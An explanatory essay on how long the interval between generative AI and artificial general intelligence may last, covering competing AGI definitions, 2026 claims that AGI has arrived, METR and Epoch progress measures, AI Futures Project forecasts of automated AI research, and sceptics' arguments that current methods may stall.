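# How long the interval between generative AI and artificial general intelligence could last

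## What the interval is and what would end it

Generative AI is software, trained on very large amounts of data, that produces text, code, images or other output on request. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do almost any mental task a capable human can. Generative AI has been in wide public use since late 2022, and AGI, by most definitions, does not yet exist. The interval between the two has so far lasted about four years, and informed people disagree widely about how much longer it will last.

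The interval could last for generations. In *AGI Progress Report*, a letter from the early days of the chatbot boom, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that the field had made one year of exciting progress in what might be a "50- or 100-year journey". If he is right, children now at school will grow old alongside machines that write and program well but still lack something that people have. The interval could also be over already. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia both said that AGI had come. The disagreement is partly about what machines can do and partly about what "AGI" means.

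### Where it starts and where it stops

The interval starts in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI had let developers use an earlier language model, GPT-3, since 2020, but few people outside the field had ever typed a question into a language model. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the research organisation RAND (language models drafted most of its text, and the human researchers checked it). This report counts from the public release because the interval is a period in which people live and work with capable machines that are not general, and that requires people to be using them. The invention of such machines would also be hard to date, since models improved by degrees and no single day stands out as the one when they became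 capable.

The interval ends when AGI exists, even if only inside the company that built it. The two ends are therefore dated differently, and the public could learn of the end late. Companies do hold back their best models. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for a famous open problem in mathematics, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and credited it to an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which it had just released. Dating the end from public release would avoid this problem, but it would overlook that a very capable system can speed up research inside a laboratory long before anyone outside can use it, which matters a great deal to the length of the interval.

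### From predicting words to taking actions

A language model begins as a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. Its developers feed it text and have it guess the next word (or, more precisely, the next token, which is a word or a piece of one). After each batch of guesses, an automatic procedure nudges the numbers to make the correct next words more likely. Over trillions of words, the guesses become very good. Some researchers think this training gives the model much more than a narrow skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that predicting the next word well takes both grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world, so a model that masters language gains a much broader capacity (reported in Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, *Scientific American*, September 2026).

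Developers then train the model further by showing it examples of helpful answers, using people's ratings to favour better ones, and having it learn by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. To answer a request, the model predicts the next word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

A model that only writes text can still act if other software carries out the commands it writes, such as opening a web page or running a program. This software, which engineers call a harness, executes each command, adds the result to the model's input, and lets the model continue. Over a few hundred rounds, the model can complete a job by searching, programming, testing and correcting its work. Such a system is an agent, and by 2026 the leading models routinely work this way. OpenAI promotes Astra for its use of computers and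 for tasks that people delegate to it.

Systems like Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, are generative but not (or not clearly) general, so they belong inside the interval as much as the chatbots of 2022 do. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on One Useful Thing, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes telling the model to launch a business that would need no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, and he doubts that it could have done so without a few hours of human work a week. He also had it write a research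 paper, which came out at 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

### Three ways to define AGI

One way to define AGI is by a score across a set of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of test results, and gives each a tenth of the total score. A system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

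That zero reveals a weakness in the scoring. The total is a plain sum, so a system with perfect marks in the other nine abilities and no lasting memory would score 90%, though it might still be far from AGI. A worker who forgot each day by the next morning would be less than 90% as useful as one who remembered. Hendrycks and colleagues do say that their score measures mental abilities and does not directly predict automation.

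Another family of definitions starts from the work AI can do, which matters more to employers. *‘It’s missing something’* (Milmo and Kerr, 2025) gives OpenAI's definition as a highly autonomous system that can do a human's job, while the company's founding charter refers to most economically valuable work. Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks count and how many make "most". Small changes in wording greatly change what qualifies as AGI. Mollick defines it as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, and adds that this excludes most actual jobs, in which computer work is only one task among many.

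The remaining approach looks at how a system learns and ignores what it can already do. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a well-known series of tests, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The reasoning is that a system can score well on almost anything if its developers train it on enough examples, whereas a person can handle things nobody prepared them for. So the foundation's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions this takes the player compared with ordinary people.

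Someone could argue either that GPT-6 Astra is AGI or that it isn't by choosing among the three definitions. On learning efficiency, it does remarkably well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a harness with OpenAI's own memory features, the model solved nearly everything and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, though it scored far lower in ARC Prize's standard harness. On human work, the case for calling it AGI is unproven. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, finds no public evidence that Astra is better than people at most economically valuable work, and calls it "proto-AGI". On breadth, the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025 cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5, because Astra came out almost a year later.

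Aguilera Briones (2026) ran a more systematic version of this exercise in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under psychometric and learning-based definitions, and it remained undecided under economic ones for lack of evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise illustrates the problem without measuring it. Still, it seems right that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition, and this applies to every forecast of when the interval will end.

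### The claim that AGI is already here

The most careful case that AGI has already arrived appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They conclude that some artificial systems are now generally intelligent by reasonable standards, if we compare them fairly with humans and stop favouring the human way of doing things (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that the argument moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though they were the same.

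Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. On this view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. If generality alone is enough for AGI, it arrived some years ago, and the interval ended almost as soon as it began. But almost everyone who asks when AGI will come means a system that is both general and as good as a capable person, so the *Nature* argument has to establish level as well as generality.

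Business leaders have used the term more loosely. Earlier in 2026, according to the trade magazine R&D World, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told an interviewer that AGI had been achieved, by which he meant an agent that could build a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. At about that time Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described himself as "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years but thought it would still be "jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. After Astra's release in September, both men went further. Huang posted that AGI had arrived, as Kanchwala reported in *'AGI Has Arrived'*, and Brockman said he thought "we're there". The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that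 neither man named a definition or a test. Both men also lead companies that gain from the claim, which is a reason to want a test, though it doesn't make the claim false.

ARC Prize's results were the best available evidence that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize calls the model a step change but says explicitly that it is not claiming Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who adopted the term AGI when it was still disreputable, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself.

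By November the argument had moved on to superintelligence, AI far beyond the human level. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs over the result and found every step valid. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. One reader, quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. LeCun's example doesn't settle much on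 its own, because driving is partly a bodily skill and AGI as defined at the outset concerns the mind, but his point about how little practice people need is harder to dismiss.

By the definition used here, the interval is probably still open. Mollick's verdict of "almost" fits the evidence better than Huang's announcement, since nobody has yet shown a system that can do the full range of a capable person's mental work without human intervention. But this judgment is much less certain than it would have been in 2023. If Brockman is right, the interval has already ended, after a little under four years.

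### When AGI exists and when people feel it

A second confusion, independent of the first, is over which event a forecast refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, when people build it into widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between these can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories took up electricity. The gaps can also be short, as ChatGPT's rapid adoption in its first two months showed, and a capable enough AI might help with its own adoption. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

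The interval, as defined here, ends when AGI first exists, however long its diffusion through firms and daily life then takes. Flat productivity and a booming chatbot market are therefore both weak evidence of how near AGI is. Definitions based on work make existence harder to separate from diffusion, because the most convincing proof that a system *could* replace most workers would be that it had started to. Diffusion would be well under way by then, so anyone who waits for that proof will date the end of the interval years too late.

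### Two measures of progress

Much of the evidence on how fast the interval is closing comes from two measurements. The time horizon is the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take over each. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, of the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and β says how steeply success falls away as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h, the chance is one half. A stricter reader can solve for an 80% chance instead, which gives a shorter horizon (a quarter as long if β is 1). The hours are human hours. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work for two hours; it may finish in minutes. It means that the model has an even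 chance on a task that would take a skilled person two hours.

The capabilities index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Any single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near full marks. Epoch takes the scores of many models on many benchmarks and jointly estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, by finding the values that best reproduce the scores. This puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Neither the index nor the time horizon has a point marked "AGI", so both can show how fast models are improving much better than how far they are from AGI.

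### Four views of what comes next

Some researchers expect AI to take over so much of AI research that the interval ends within a few years. Others expect present methods to stall short of AGI, however much money and computing power companies put into them. A third view is that general ability will develop over decades as AI systems master one kind of work after another. Some people want to prolong the interval deliberately, by agreeing not to build AGI and building only AI that assists people without pursuing goals of its own.

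## Why AI-assisted research could end the interval within a few years

Until recently, people did nearly all the work of building a language model, so progress depended on how many good researchers a company could hire and how much computing power it could buy. Those who expect a short interval think AI has begun to remove the limit on researchers. If they are right, anyone who projects the pace of 2023 or 2024 forward will predict AGI too late, because researchers then had little help from AI.

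### From writing code to choosing what to try

AI research consists largely of writing software, running experiments with it, and deciding which experiments are worth the time and computing power. On the compression argument, models take over the software first, because a computer can check much of it automatically and so give them plenty of practice. They then take over running the experiments, which includes starting training runs, watching for faults and analysing the results. Finally, they take over deciding what to try. Each handover lets a company do more research in a month, so its next model is better or comes sooner, and that model can take over more of the work. Once models do all the research, a company can run more AI researchers by adding computers.

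Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is ten years away at the pace of research without AI's help. If AI doubles that pace once, the wait falls to five years. If the pace instead doubles every year, the first year brings two years' worth of progress, the second four and the third eight, so AGI arrives after two and a half years. Even the hundred years that Andrew Ng thought possible would shrink to less than six, so how far away AGI is now matters little if the pace can keep doubling.

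The handover of coding to AI is well under way, at least by the companies' own figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By November, when OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report (2026), agents were finishing 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure had risen from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The handover is also far from complete, since agents succeeded only a quarter of the time at writing the software that serves models to users.

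Agents also run some of the experiments. They managed 79% of training-run monitoring jobs but only 35% of launches, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports. OpenAI's experimenters ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025, though they also had much more computing power.

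Choosing what to try is still mostly human work. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. This is a small hint that AI could take over this last part of research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a team based at Princeton gave agents six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results.

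It is harder to establish whether all this makes the next model arrive sooner. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was roughly twice as fast as before and attributed most of the increase to AI. Mother Jones noted that OpenAI found only a small increase at its own company on a similar measure. All later steps in the chain are predictions. Nobody has yet seen AI choose a laboratory's research directions better than its best people do, or seen one speed-up lead to the next until AGI arrived.

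### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has done the most to estimate dates based on this argument. It became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The group now maintains a mathematical model with three main milestones. An automated coder is AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

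AGI as defined at the outset requires only the level of a capable person. TED-AI is a higher bar, so the interval would be over by the time it arrived. A superhuman AI researcher wouldn't necessarily end the interval, because it could be superb at designing training runs and still be bad at running a school. But it could work on whatever abilities AI still lacked, such as lasting memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

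The date of the automated coder depends on how much "effective compute" it requires, meaning the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The group first estimated this from METR's time horizons. The trouble was that nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. In August 2026, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group added two other ways of estimating it, from AI companies' revenue and from coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Uplift is their favourite, and a simple version of the method takes one line:

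U(t) − 1 = (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here U₀ is the uplift today, U(t) is the uplift after t months, and d is the number of months the excess over 1 takes to double. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the formula subtracts 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of ten months, it would arrive in early 2030.

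Both the present uplift and its doubling time are very uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months, a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because one of the models involved was well above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues. Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's study of developers found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR considered this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

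In the model, once AI does the coding, the main limit on research is "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them. Two laboratories with the same computers and equally good programmers will progress at different rates if one wastes fewer experiments. The date of the superhuman AI researcher depends largely on how fast AI improves at this skill. How soon TED-AI follows depends on whether the extra research more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the shortage of computing power to test them. An August update made very fast jumps less likely in the model by requiring a new training run before a better algorithm could improve the AI doing the research.

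### The forecasts of 2026

The first three forecasts in the table are medians, meaning that the forecaster thought the milestone was as likely to arrive before that date as after it. In November, both men thought the milestone would likely arrive during 2027.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
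| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change came mostly from the time horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) adopted METR's revised series, in which horizons grew faster, and found that the newest models fit the trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-success horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The old method left a lot of room for personal judgements like this one. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

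The forecasts changed less in August 2026. Estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the authors found mildly encouraging, but their uncertainty was still enormous. Lifland, one of the best-known forecasters of fast progress, gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070, which would make the interval last nearly half a century or more.

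Then METR published its findings on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from them, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was making progress there about 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI, an AI that could automate all white-collar work, arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The change was larger than the table suggests, because the milestone Lifland now expected in 2027 was harder than the one he had previously forecast for 2030. Both forecasts assume no major deliberate slowdown. If TED-AI arrives by the end of 2027, the interval will have lasted about five years at most.

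### Expectations in and around the laboratories

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was making strong progress towards its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI describes this researcher as working under human supervision, so the company could meet its target and still fall well short of the AI Futures Project's milestone.

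Anthropic has been bolder, predicting "powerful AI", its chief executive Dario Amodei's term for something like AGI, by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, called the prediction unlikely to come true. Amodei has since called for the whole industry to slow down. The company is more measured about its own research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in reply to METR that AI was speeding up the work, "but it's hard to say exactly how much" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

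Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, draws a stronger conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She argues that if overall progress has doubled in speed, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two, perhaps ten, because their ideas also take computing power to test and get harder to find. If the acceleration keeps compounding, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

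Paul Christiano, who formerly led safety work at the US government's AI institute and joined OpenAI's board in September, has also moved toward shorter timelines. When he joined, he wrote that full automation of AI research could take "anywhere from several months to several years" (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Two months later, speaking as a private citizen, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continued without a slowdown (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). He reasons partly by analogy with mathematics, arguing that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had, and that machine learning is a similar kind of work. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he grants that machine learning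 is messier and depends more on computing power, but says companies are also putting much more money into automating it. The analogy seems weakest to me on computing power, because a mathematician can check a proof with few resources, while testing an idea about training may require an expensive training run.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers the field on his blog thezvi, accepts the direction of these forecasts but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks anyone who changed their mind because of METR should have done so months earlier, since the companies had been describing the same thing all along.

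The agreement among these people is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them discuss one another's work before it is published (Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's post, and Cotra and Christiano are married), and they were all reacting to the same few pieces of news.

### How good the forecasters' record is

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. Its scenario had AI research taking off in 2027, by the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder alone was late 2029, and by November the group was back at 2027. These reversals aren't a problem in themselves, because a good forecaster's dates should move both ways. If they only ever moved later, the forecaster could have seen the pattern and corrected for it in advance. The size of the moves is more worrying. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved about three years earlier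 in a single autumn, mainly because of one report, so the earlier evidence can't have settled very much.

When the group graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025, it also found that events had moved about 65% as fast as the scenario. A writer at Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the group had predicted. Revenue later overtook the prediction, and in August the group put the overall pace at 70 to 90%. In November it estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Unless one of the two estimates of the speed-up is badly wrong, the quantity that matters most to compression went from far behind the scenario to well ahead of it within a year.

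In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The group's model predicted too little speed-up, which is good evidence against the suspicion that the group designed it to produce alarming dates. But this is less reassuring about the new forecast, because such an unlikely result may mean that the model is wrong. It may also mean that 1.7 is too high, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

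Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. They continued to use it, but kept only the simulated histories that matched the speed-up of 1.7. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. I wouldn't put much weight on that date, since it comes from a small and unusual share of the model's runs. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecasts moved later.

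Their simpler methods don't use the full model, and most of them give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. One extends the recent growth of research taste in a straight line, another extends the trend in how much faster employees say AI makes them, and another extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated. The calculations differ, but they rely heavily on information from one company, Anthropic. If its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if its recent progress was unusually fast by chance, several of the dates will move later together.

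## Why present methods may stall short of AGI

The forecasts of AGI in 2027 and 2028 assume that models which keep improving at coding and research will learn, or help invent, everything else that general intelligence requires. Several of the field's best-known researchers doubt this. They think large language models lack some ability that people have, and that more data and bigger computers won't supply it. If they're right, models could keep improving for some years at the tasks companies train them for, then stall despite continued funding until somebody has a new idea. The sceptics disagree about what the missing ability is, and later evidence has supported some of their proposals better than others.

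### Learning on the job and from a few examples

A language model stops learning when its developers finish training it. If a user corrects a mistake, the model can use the correction for the rest of the conversation and can read a note about it in a later one, but its parameters don't change. It lacks continual learning, the lasting improvement that people get from doing a job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the best-known version of this objection in 2025. He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives the next one written instructions about what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions were.

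Notes seem to work better for some tasks than for learning the saxophone. Astra did better at ARC Prize's games when it used OpenAI's memory features, although a game is much shorter than a job.

Machines also need far more practice than people, and LeCun's example of driving gives a rough sense of the gap. A learner in Florida has to log 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. At 30 miles an hour the learner covers 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven about 130,000 times as far. That exaggerates the difference, because Waymo's cars kept adding miles long after they could drive well enough to carry passengers, but even a hundredth of their distance would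 be more than a thousand times the learner's. Language models have the same weakness, since they train on trillions of words while a child learns to talk from perhaps tens of millions.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the central problem is that models generalise much worse than people do. He calls the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could reliably get better models by buying more computers and gathering more data. He says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer). His opinion carries some weight because he did as much as anyone to show that scaling works, with the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012. But he also has an interest in the answer, as Huang and Brockman do in theirs, because his company's investors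 are betting that he is right.

### Predicting what an action will do

Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, meaning an internal picture of how things behave that lets a person predict what an action will lead to. A small child, for example, knows without trying it that a cup pushed off a table will fall. LeCun left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, and founded a startup, AMI Labs, to pursue a different approach.

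A program could learn such things by watching video and predicting the next picture. But a generative model has to fill in every pixel, including reflections on the cup that are hard to predict and don't matter. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses the picture into a more abstract description that leaves out most of the detail, and then predicts the next description. Before acting, a planner can use these predictions to compare actions, such as pushing the cup or lifting it, and pick the one that leads closest to the goal. On command, a robot running V-JEPA 2, a version that Meta built, moved objects it had never seen before. LeCun and his colleagues hope the same kind of planning will eventually work for abstract goals, such as launching a product in a new market, which people break into steps and then into smaller steps.

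Transformer notes that this kind of planning has so far worked only for fairly short, specific tasks. The robot is evidence that JEPA can do something useful, but language models may still be able to learn cause and effect in some other way, and an agent that surveys 201 local governments to start a newsletter is already doing a fair amount of planning. Even if LeCun is right about what language models are missing, the interval may not become much longer, because the companies that build them may add it. At the start of 2025, Google DeepMind announced its own work on models that simulate the world.

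### Grasping a rule

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has been making a related criticism since the 1990s. In one of his early demonstrations, a small neural network learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even and so ended in 0. Given an odd number, the network copied the other digits but changed the last one to 0. This was a reasonable inference from its training examples, but a person would have seen that the rule was to copy every digit.

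Today's models can copy binary numbers without trouble, but Marcus claims that they still fail wherever the training examples run out. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to any input. His claim is hard to refute because companies keep adding examples, so when a model succeeds, it is unclear whether it has grasped the rule or only seen more cases.

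François Chollet, who created the ARC tests and co-founded ARC Prize, made the complaint easier to check. Each of his original puzzles from 2019 shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a rule, such as the largest shape always turning red, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued that language models mostly retrieve and adapt patterns from their training, so they would fail on rules that were not in it, and for several years they did. Astra's results on the latest version of the test are strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot work out unfamiliar rules at all, but they don't show how well the skill carries over to messier work.

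### Having an original idea

In February 2025 the AI researcher Cole Wyeth claimed that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". He argued in *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (2025) that a person who had memorised as much chemistry and biology as these models would surely have noticed something new. He concluded that the models must lack a kind of thinking that more facts won't provide.

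Wyeth blamed the training method, because predicting the next token, with a fixed amount of computation for each, gives a model little reason to learn to deliberate. One reader objected that training also adjusts how the model processes early tokens to help it predict much later ones, so it does learn to prepare ahead. Wyeth agreed that this undid an important part of his argument. Another reader pointed out that a model can perform only a limited number of computational steps before it has to output a token. Wyeth still doubted that writing out long chains of reasoning would help much, because he suspected that nobody knew how to train a model to think towards a goal.

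The AI safety researcher Abram Demski replied with a story he had heard about a chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change, which worked, and the chemist could not find the idea anywhere online. The story is second-hand and the insight is small, but it is still an example of a language model producing one. When others asked Wyeth what would change his mind, he said that a correct and reasonably novel paper in mathematics or theoretical physics, with AI as the main contributor, would change it completely.

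By November 2026, the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs had come very close to meeting that test. People can dispute how much of the Riemann proof was Claude's work and whether the Navier–Stokes proof will hold up, but the claim that language models contribute nothing new is no longer plausible.

Another of Wyeth's readers had complained that nearly all humans would fail his test too, which makes it a strange test for general intelligence. Wyeth answered that models also fell short on more ordinary work, since he didn't see them managing a project that would take a mediocre mid-level employee a week or a month. That shortfall has shrunk but not disappeared, since OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks of four to eight hours.

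In 2025 Thane Ruthenis, another independent writer on AI, made a version of the argument that fits the later evidence better. He expected training by trial and error to produce excellent results where a computer can check the answer, and little improvement elsewhere. He also thought that models never learn a general way to keep thinking for as long as a problem requires, so each further gain would take steeply more computing power. Answers are easier to check in mathematics than in almost any other field, so he should have expected something like a run of great proofs. The failure of agents in the Princeton experiment, where success depended on the judgement of the papers' authors, also fits his argument. But he also dismissed the improvements since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as superficial, which is hard to reconcile with the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

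### How widely researchers share these doubts

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research, together with a survey of its community. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a set of brief forum posts, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

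About a fifth of the survey's 475 respondents were students, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research (AAAI, 2025), so most worked outside the companies that build the largest models. Respondents could skip topics, and only slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may also be based on far fewer than 475 answers. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, overgeneralizes from this sample.

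The respondents who answered the reasoning questions leaned towards Marcus. 62% of them said at least half of the technique behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. It isn't obvious what half of a technique would be, and the question measures general sympathy with his view more than a prediction.

The question about scaling had no date, which matters more for the interval. Someone could think that scaling alone will fail and still expect AGI by 2030, because other people are working on other ideas. The term "current approach" is also unclear. Training models to reason by trial and error was new at the time, and only some respondents may have counted it. The answers also came before the mathematical results of 2026, so a new survey could turn out quite differently.

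The AI100 study, which Stanford University has run since 2014, is a better guide to recent expert opinion. Every five years, a panel assesses the state of AI. The 2026 panel, twelve people led by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, reported in November that scaling was "running into data and compute constraints" and that the frontier was shifting towards reasoning, where a model uses more computation on each request (quoted by Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Constantin (2026) explains in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel meant new, high-quality data is getting scarce and the computing power for the best models costs too much.

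That headline, too, is stronger than the finding. A shortage of data or money is a different problem from a missing ability, and the panel didn't predict a stall. It wrote that if the present pace continued, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five had. Stanford HAI, which runs the study, had already declared in its *2026 AI Index Report* that AI capability "is not plateauing". The two statements are compatible if companies are getting their gains from new methods as the old ones become too expensive. The field has already found at least one replacement for sheer size, which is some evidence against a long stall.

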